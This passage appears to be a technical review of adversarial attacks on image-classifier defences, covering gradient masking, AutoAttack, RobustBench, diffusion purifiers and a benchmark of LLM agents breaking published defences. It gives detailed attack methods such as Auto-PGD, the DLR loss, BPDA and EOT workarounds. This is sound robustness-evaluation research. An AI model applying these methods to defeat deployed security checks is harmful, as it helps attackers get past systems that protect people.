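Some failures came from coding errors. In Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the PGD attack left out the sign function, so its steps shrank with the gradient and nearly stopped wherever the cross-entropy was flat. At a budget of 0.1, this attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with cross-entropy and over 32 percent with the margin loss, a much larger gap than usual. The detector used the same faulty PGD to count how many steps an image needs to cross a decision boundary.

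The error-correcting codes paper reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. The paper cited the steep fall in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking. The reported accuracy was too high because a chain of logarithms and exponentials, which cancel out mathematically, made the gradients numerically unstable.

Randomness caused other mistakes. The mixup inference paper averaged the finished perturbations from several PGD attacks, but averaging failed attacks seldom gives a successful one. Averaging the gradients at every step works better. The generative classifier was so random that it mislabelled even unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker who submitted the same image 20 times would have a 64 to 88 percent chance of getting at least one error.

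### How much a program can do

This kind of testing takes expert time, and its result depends on who does it. Even the designers of these defences, who knew them best, ran attacks that were too weak. Testing that only a few specialists can carry out is hard to standardise, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" gives two reasons why tailored attacks can't be automated. First, AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, only partly broke two defences that tailored attacks broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to many others, such as detectors. Second, the paper proposes an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The theorem is a good argument against relying on any fixed attack. It is less convincing against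 a program that reads a defence's code and designs an attack to match, since it would also apply to a human expert.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work of designing attacks. Their program combines search methods, losses and network changes such as BPDA from earlier attacks. It first looks for a layer whose removal or replacement makes the network easier to attack. It then tries many combinations of attack and loss on a few images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. The best attack becomes the first in a sequence, and the next search concentrates on the images it failed on.

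On 10 of 24 defences, the program found 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or slightly better on the rest. But it can use only parts that people have supplied. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that inventing truly new attacks could not yet be fully automated.

Checking an attack is easier to standardise than designing one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed planting an adversarial example to see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the check works as follows:

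1. Draw random images well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep all the defence's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every image at the limit is an adversarial example for the new model.
4. Run the original attack on this model. Also try about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries, to see how hard the task is.

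An attack that fails this check is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to another set of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Passing the check doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, because the planted example may be easier to find than a natural one.

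### AutoAdvExBench

Language models that write and run code could in principle automate tailored attacks entirely. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published image defences. They started with 612,495 papers and used a simple classifier to find about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning. They used a language model to narrow these to 1,652 possible defences, then manually chose 211 clearly different ones with public code and tried to run them. Most still didn't work after a few hours of effort, often because they needed outdated software. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers.

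They added 24 implementations from a self-study course on evaluating robustness. These are also defences from the literature, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The results have a clear pattern:

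| Attacker | Teaching code broken (%) | Research code broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best combination of agents | 87 | 37 |

The last two rows come from the final version of the paper, published in July 2025 by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

The agents in the earlier version worked through four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend it to PGD. Sonnet 3.7 completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research implementations, so it failed to run 20 of them at all. Many defences alter the image in ordinary Python code that is hard to make differentiable. None of the agents broke any of the 16 implementations written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Without those 16, Sonnet 3.7's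 success rate would have been 31 percent.

Masked gradients stopped the agents at the later stages. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient unrelated to the defence. When PGD followed a useless gradient, the agent never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues had spent most of their paper explaining this part of the work.

Messy code probably explains only part of the gap between the two sets. The research set includes several variants of adversarial training, such as TRADES and MART, and some of these may be too robust for any attack to count as a break. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model keeps about 44 percent accuracy under the best known attacks, just over half of its 87 percent accuracy on clean images. A perfect attacker might therefore score well below 100 percent.

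Six of the thirteen defences of 2020 are also in the research set, which allows a rough comparison with experts. Agents broke k-Winners-Take-All and mixup inference. The best agent reduced the accuracy of the error-correcting codes defence to 63 percent, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to less than 5 percent. No agent produced a working attack on the network with the new training loss, whose accuracy the experts had reduced to under 0.5 percent. Attacks on some of the defences were published before the test, so the models might have been trained on them, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its results.

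An agent that often fails can still be useful, since any success is conclusive and the early runs cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

### Newer agents

AutoAdvExBench seems to have no published scores for models released in 2026. The public log of the agents' runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Sonnet 3.7. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026) still cited the figures from March 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 37 percent figure is probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

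Research on language models suggests that agents can also help invent attacks. *Claudini*, a March 2026 study, had agents try to improve attack algorithms through repeated experiments, and reports white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. However, the agents had a score to improve at every attempt, and a masked gradient can make such a score misleading.

Agents can already reliably carry out a test that someone else has designed. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) gave three models written instructions for auditing systems that predict patients' outcomes. The agents had to program four tests from pseudocode, including FGSM and a simplified Boundary Attack, and combine the results into one score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of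 18. Its failures included arithmetic errors and empty reports. The instructions specified which attacks to use, so the agents didn't have to work out why an attack was failing or design a better one.

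## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a fixed test in place of hand-tuned attacks

Many of the broken defences had looked strong because their designers ran PGD or CW with unsuitable settings. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to choose. It runs the same four attacks on every classifier and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

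Researchers still use it this way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports PGD and CW results for its defence, but adds AutoAttack as the test "widely considered as the most reliable".

### Where ordinary PGD goes wrong

Standard PGD uses a fixed step size, which doesn't guarantee that the search will converge to the best point, even on simple convex problems. In Croce and Hein's tests, the most effective step size also varied between classifiers.

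PGD also updates the same way whether or not it is making progress. On robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the loss levelled off after a few steps and stayed there for the rest of a 1,000-step run. Very small steps delayed the plateau but didn't improve the result. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

The cross-entropy loss causes a separate problem, already seen with defensive distillation: scaling up the logits can remove its gradient without changing the predicted label. Here the first of three classes is correct:

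| Logits | Probability of the second class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 2000, 1000, 0 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ (stored as 0) | 0 |

In the last row the gradient is also zero, so PGD never moves. Croce and Hein found this fault in a CIFAR-10 network from 2019. At ε = 0.031, the network's accuracy was 79.67 percent when their improved version of PGD used cross-entropy, but 44.50 percent when it used a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work.

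### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and a step size that adjusts itself. The tester chooses only the number of steps. A run works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole L∞ budget at once.
2. At each step, compute the ordinary PGD update, z, and combine it with the previous movement: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).
3. Remember the image with the highest loss so far.
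4. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
5. After halving, go back to the best image and continue from there.

In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stage lets the attack explore the whole budget with large steps. Later stages search more closely around the best image found so far, and the step size can fall to ε/64 by step 93.

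The two-pixel problem that illustrated PGD earlier shows what momentum adds. Its loss is δ₁ − 0.5·δ₂ + 20·δ₁·δ₂, with each change between −0.1 and 0.1. Starting from zero with a step of 0.2, ordinary PGD jumps to (0.1, −0.1), then to (−0.1, 0.1), and alternates between these two corners forever. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size but finds the maximum:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
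| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.025 | 0.025 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | −0.0375 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

At step 2, momentum stops the image short of the opposite corner. The next step takes it to a point where both gradient entries are positive, and the search then climbs directly to the best corner.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the CW margin loss. Most of the exceptions were models on which PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. These models probably had masked gradients, because PGD behaves more like a random search when its steps are that large.

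### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The loss that ignores scale is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z*) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, z* is the largest logit among the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −1,000/2,000, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula contains only differences between logits. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

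The numerator, with its minus sign, is the untargeted form of the CW margin. In the same example, the margin goes from −1 to −1,000, but its gradient keeps the same sign, so L∞ PGD takes the same steps. Croce and Hein warn only that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin's gradient too. The denominator matters more in practice because it changes as the attack alters the image. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −2) both give a margin of −1, but the DLR is −0.5 for the first and −0.25 for the second. At the same margin, the DLR loss is therefore higher when one rival class is well ahead of the other rivals, which helps the attack concentrate on that class.

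Across the 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00 percent with cross-entropy, 49.46 with the CW margin and 48.53 with DLR. DLR was only slightly stronger than the CW margin on average, but it avoided some bad failures. On one model, the CW margin left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points on any model. On models trained for L2 robustness, the three losses gave similar results.

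AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR with a slightly different denominator. It targets the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this lowered accuracy further than five untargeted runs did on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12.5 points.

### FAB and Square Attack

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, then Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, then two attacks of other kinds. Each later attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

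FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, comes from an earlier paper by Croce and Hein, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Like CW, it is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and moves towards the closest point on it. AutoAttack counts the image as broken if the resulting change fits within ε. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much computation on ImageNet, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version aimed at nine wrong classes.

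Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the model's class scores, not its gradients. At each step, it picks a random square region of the image and changes the pixels there by as much as the budget allows. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class falls. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives a formula for this lead, which is the CW margin with its sign reversed. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search moves from large regions to details. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image.

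The other three attacks all follow gradients, so masked gradients can stop all of them, as happened to PGD and CW on the MNIST model under the L2 norm. Square Attack doesn't have this weakness, and it was the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It found lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had required 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some of the original results used only part of the test set, so differences of a point or less mean little.

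The table shows the percentage of images that some of these models still classified correctly. "CE" is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and "DLR" is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. The last row is an MNIST model at ε = 0.3, and the others are CIFAR-10 models at about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | CE | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2017) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
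| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Kernelised manifold mapping | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every attack except DLR failed badly on at least one of these models. FAB broke no images on k-Winners-Take-All, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28 percent. The combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack because different attacks break different images. The largest drop was 64 points, on the MNIST model, and the largest on CIFAR-10 was 40 points, for bilateral adversarial training.

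For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged each Auto-PGD gradient over 20 draws, as in EOT. They left out FAB because, like CW, it stops too close to the decision boundary. All nine robust accuracies were lower than originally reported, by 6 to 38 points.

Several of the defences published with claims of record robustness did worse than the 2017 adversarially trained model. But AutoAttack still overestimated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone reduced the defence's accuracy to 8 percent on a sample of 500 images.

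### The rules of RobustBench

With a fixed test, researchers could rank defences on one list. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up such a list in *RobustBench*, which grew to more than 120 evaluations and offers over 80 of the models for download. To qualify, a classifier must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero, which excludes defences that round the input, such as thermometer encoding.
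- It always gives the same output for the same image, which excludes ME-Net and random resizing.
- It runs no optimisation loop when it classifies an image, which excludes Defense-GAN.

Entrants must also have a public paper and share their model's weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. One CIFAR-10 evaluation took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor, and repeating it with different random seeds changed the result by only about 0.02 points.

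The main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists use an L∞ budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 also has a list for an L2 budget of 0.5. The ImageNet list uses an L∞ budget of 4/255 and a fixed sample of 5,000 images. Other lists measure accuracy on common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

Croce and colleagues accept adaptive attacks from outside researchers. The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's result beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and ranks models by the lower figure. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, a known sign of masked gradients. The k-Winners-Take-All result prompted this warning. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts on that model, the model's accuracy fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent.

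Outside attacks have barely changed the scores of ordinary adversarially trained models. The MultiTargeted attack lowered one 2021 entry on RobustBench from 66.58 to 66.56 percent. Scores have dropped more for models with extra components. A model with a component based on differential equations fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent under a transfer attack from the network it was built on. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack and would have led the list, but an attack using BPDA reduced its score to 73.10 percent. Its score on the CIFAR-100 list was similarly corrected from 44.78 to 42.25 percent.

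### The leading models

*Robust Principles* (2023), by Peng and colleagues, raised the CIFAR-10 record to 71.07 percent by changing the network's architecture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then reached 73.71 percent with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. That model still led in April 2026. On ImageNet, MIMIR, a training method applied to a large transformer network, led the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain with 59.68 percent in May 2026.

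| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, largest model | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| | The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller model | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| | Peng and colleagues | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| | Adversarial training (2017) | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| | Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
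| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| | Ordinary training, smaller network | 76.52 | 0.00 |

The newest CIFAR-10 entries in April 2026 dated from 2024, so the list may be missing better models published since.

The highest-ranked models are still variants of adversarial training. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now within about a point of the ordinary model in the table, compared with almost eight points for the 2017 model. But the ordinary model was trained without the extra synthetic images, so the comparison may favor the robust ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with a wider set of undefended networks, which RobustBench mostly leaves out. It finds that the newest models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but that a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100. The leading CIFAR-100 model has an accuracy of 75.22 percent on clean images and 42.66 percent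 under attack.

### How far scaling can go, and what full marks would mean

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why CIFAR-10, a small and old dataset, was still unsolved. They adversarially trained hundreds of networks with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For training images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

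loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Two versions of the formula put E at about 0.5, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to roughly 90 percent accuracy under attack.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, scored about one point higher.

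Getting close to 90 percent this way would be impractical, though. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to train their best model. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond their experiments, and it assumes that training methods don't improve.

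The predicted ceiling might come from the formula, or the test might contain images that nobody could label correctly. To find out which, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images that the best model got wrong under AutoAttack, about 630 of which it also got wrong without an attack. Their average accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

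Three people and GPT-4 judged whether the attacked images still clearly showed their original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the attacked images were invalid. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake.

To score 100 percent, a model would have to call such an image a horse even when people see something else. Removing the 727 images raises the best model's accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46 to 96.46 percent. With or without them, the model is about 17 points behind people.

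The human figure is a rough estimate, since the study had only three participants, all researchers on the project. It also doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed for them, because AutoAttack targeted the network. An attack on another model would produce different images, so the 727 can't be deleted from the test for every model. The problem may also grow as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily than those made to attack ordinary ones.

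### Objections to the fixed test

Researchers can adjust a defence until it passes a public test with fixed settings, even without intending to cheat. If many groups try many ideas and publish the ones with high AutoAttack scores, some of those ideas will merely disrupt AutoAttack. RobustBench relies on outside adaptive attacks to correct such results, but someone has to take the time to design them. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and received too few. Stronger general attacks also exist. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, which left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

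Attacks can also overfit to a model. Researchers had tested so many attacks on the 2017 CIFAR-10 model that the best two differed by only 0.03 points, so Croce and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on many of the models they collected.

The entry rules exclude whole families of defences. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage research on them, but argue that no standard test is reliable for these defences and that a list with inflated scores would be worse than an incomplete one. They have offered to relax the rules if such a test appears. Past results support their caution, since most of the input-rounding and randomised defences covered so far lost much of their claimed robustness under better attacks. But the rules would also exclude a new defence of this kind that worked, so its absence from the list isn't evidence against it.

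Another objection is that real attackers don't have to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Croce and colleagues agree that a high rank doesn't show that a model is safe to deploy. They consider the limit realistic when an attacker can submit a digital image directly, but attacks in the physical world are usually quite different. They also point out that training for this kind of robustness is useful outside security, for example to produce networks that adapt better to new tasks.

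Robustness at 8/255 may not carry over to bad weather such as fog. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network was 74.4 percent accurate, while three networks from the L∞ list scored between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. But fog is an unfavourable case. Averaged over all the corruptions in the benchmark, the ordinary network scored 73.46 percent and one of the best L∞-trained networks scored 82.82 percent.

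## Recent defences that passed standard tests and then failed

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, would not qualify for RobustBench because its output for a given image is partly random. Its inventors tested it with AutoAttack, and it scored higher than adversarially trained networks of the same size. Better attacks have since reduced its score to well below theirs. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, also did well under AutoAttack, but researchers later re-tested it and found that its gradients were masked.

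### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure uses such a model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it, much as PixelDefend did with an earlier kind of generative model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, describe two stages:

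1. Shrink the image x slightly and add random noise n: x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step, with a little fresh noise at each step, and classify the result.

The constant a, which sets the amount of noise, is about 0.9 at the level used for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, roughly five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images more alike, but too much noise also erases what the image shows. The purifier needs no adversarial examples for training and can protect an existing classifier without changing it.

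An attacker faces two difficulties in computing the gradient of the whole system. Backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps, and DiffPure takes about 100. The noise also makes each gradient a single random draw. Nie and colleagues handled the randomness with EOT, using 20 draws. To avoid storing intermediate results, they used the adjoint method, which starts from the purified image and solves a second equation that retraces the denoising backwards, computing the gradient as it goes.

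On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design kept 65.24 percent without extra training data.

### An inaccurate gradient

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but a computer retraces the path in finite steps, and the errors can build up. Suppose each denoising step shrinks some value by 10 percent. A retracing step of the same size enlarges it by 10 percent, leaving 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original. After 100 steps, the retraced value is only 37 percent of what it should be, so the method computes the gradient at the wrong point.

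Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shorter version of the defence. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it worked far better. These are DiffPure's accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the same budget:

| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy left (%) |
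|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity function in place of the purifier | 81.45 |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack | Shortened defence | 63.60 |
| PGD | Shortened defence | 46.84 |

Changing how PGD computed its gradient lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy by 27.5 points. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66 percent accuracy under PGD, so DiffPure went from leading it by five points to trailing it by about 19.

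PGD did better here than AutoAttack. One likely reason is that Auto-PGD goes back to the image with the highest loss so far, and when the loss is random, a poor image can have the highest loss by chance. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for these defences, with exact gradients wherever memory allows.

BPDA did worst because its usual substitute, the identity function, approximates this purifier poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images nearly the same, while diffusion purifiers alter their structure.

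A weak attack can also hide differences between defences. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers the denoising towards the submitted image to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with steering based on each of two similarity measures. Under BPDA, all three versions kept between 74 and 76 percent accuracy. Under PGD with the better gradient, the version without steering kept 38.44 percent, and the other two kept 24.06 and 6.88 percent. The steered versions probably did worse because steering towards an adversarial image restores part of the perturbation.

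*ADBM* (2024) later computed the full gradient through checkpointing, which saves only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during backpropagation. PGD with this gradient reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83 percent, so the approximation in the earlier re-test had weakened the attack only slightly.

### Averages that cancel, and attackers who try again

Even if the gradient for each random draw is accurate, the average may not be useful. Suppose raising one pixel fools the classifier in 60 percent of draws and lowering it does so in the other 40 percent. If the loss has a slope of 1 in the first group and −1.5 in the second, the average gradient is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. EOT would leave the pixel unchanged, although raising it would succeed in 60 percent of draws.

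Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found that this kind of conflict is common in diffusion purifiers. At each step, their attack estimates which random purifications a single perturbation could defeat together, and gives those more weight in the average. To save time, it backpropagates through only one representative purification.

Wang and colleagues also changed what counts as a success, because someone trying to get past a login check can resubmit the same image until one random draw lets it through. They reported both the average accuracy over ten purifications and the share of images that the system classified correctly all ten times.

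Their comparison includes *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers that adds a loss at intermediate stages of the denoising. The results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, at 8/255, are:

| Attack | Average accuracy (%) | Correct in all ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 |
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 |
| AutoAttack with the DiffAttack loss | 57.60 | 33.79 |
| PGD | 52.73 | 31.05 |
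| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 |

The PGD figure is higher than the 46.84 percent in the previous table because the classifier is larger. Lee and Kim measured 51.13 percent with a classifier of that size. DiffHammer therefore lowered the average by about ten more points.

The last column uses a stricter standard, so its figures can't be compared directly with ordinary robust accuracy. Even without an attacker, DiffPure mislabels almost a quarter of the images at least once in ten tries. The standard suits a system that allows repeated attempts, such as a login check, better than one that processes each image once.

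Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the gradient code of all the earlier re-tests, including DiffHammer's. In some code, rounding made the forward and backward passes run the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels. Code for purifiers such as GDMP ignored the path by which the submitted image steers the denoising. Many tests also averaged too few draws, so Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. With these faults fixed, robust accuracy fell below 17.19 percent when the attacker needed only one of several tries to succeed. They also found that DiffAttack's losses and DiffHammer's selective weighting weakened attacks once the gradients were correct.

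This last finding conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who saw large gains from selective weighting. The disagreement matters more for choosing the next attack than for judging DiffPure, because DiffPure was much weaker in every re-test than Nie and colleagues had reported.

### How much robustness remains

Wang and colleagues' tests show that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 42.54 percent for a single submission at 8/255. An undefended network scores zero percent, the adversarially trained model of 2017 scores slightly higher than DiffPure, and the current RobustBench leader scores 73.71 percent.

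Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use, and concluded that the purifier has little ability to remove adversarial perturbations. In the original paper, Nie and colleagues had already found that removing the fresh noise from the second stage raised clean accuracy slightly, to 90.79 percent, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.64 to 39.86 percent. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence, but randomness may also have made the defence harder to attack with a poor gradient.

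If purification removed perturbations, it should help a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues reported that it did, but Lee and Kim used better gradients and found that purification lowered a large adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 69.03 to 58.24 percent. With more noise, accuracy fell to 52.97 percent. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net had also made adversarially trained networks less robust.

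A defender can purify an image many times and take a majority vote on the resulting classifications. Kassis and colleagues found that this preserved some robustness against norm-bounded attacks. They then built an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, and it reduced accuracy to about zero even with voting. However, this attack limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, as *TARO* (2026) points out, so its success doesn't refute a claim of robustness to norm-bounded changes of up to 8/255. *TARO* introduces a newer purifier and reports that it holds up much better than DiffPure against the same attack.

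### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's Ensemble Everything Everywhere classifies an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions. Many earlier ensembles had failed under better attacks, but this one had evidence that seemed to rule out masked gradients. When an attack had a large budget, the altered image looked like the wrong class to people as well. Adversarially trained networks show the same behaviour, and an attack with useless gradients would be unlikely to produce such images. The defence also scored well under AutoAttack, but not implausibly well.

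*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that masked gradients had nevertheless inflated the results, and that the defence isn't highly robust to worst-case changes. The recognisable images showed only that attacks could make progress with a large budget. A noisy gradient can be enough for that, because the attack has room to recover from steps in the wrong direction. With a small budget, the same noise can keep the attack from finding errors that exist. Attacks on ME-Net had also produced recognisable changes, although that defence had little robustness.

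### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a defence that changes only how a classifier learns. During training, the network picks a label at random, half of the time according to its own probabilities and half of the time with equal probability for every label. It receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, and the training rule makes rewarded choices more likely.

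The network is rewarded and updated only when the choice is correct, and the update is the usual cross-entropy one. With ten classes, the chance of an update is 0.05 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The method therefore amounts to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, that skips images at random and skips difficult ones more often.

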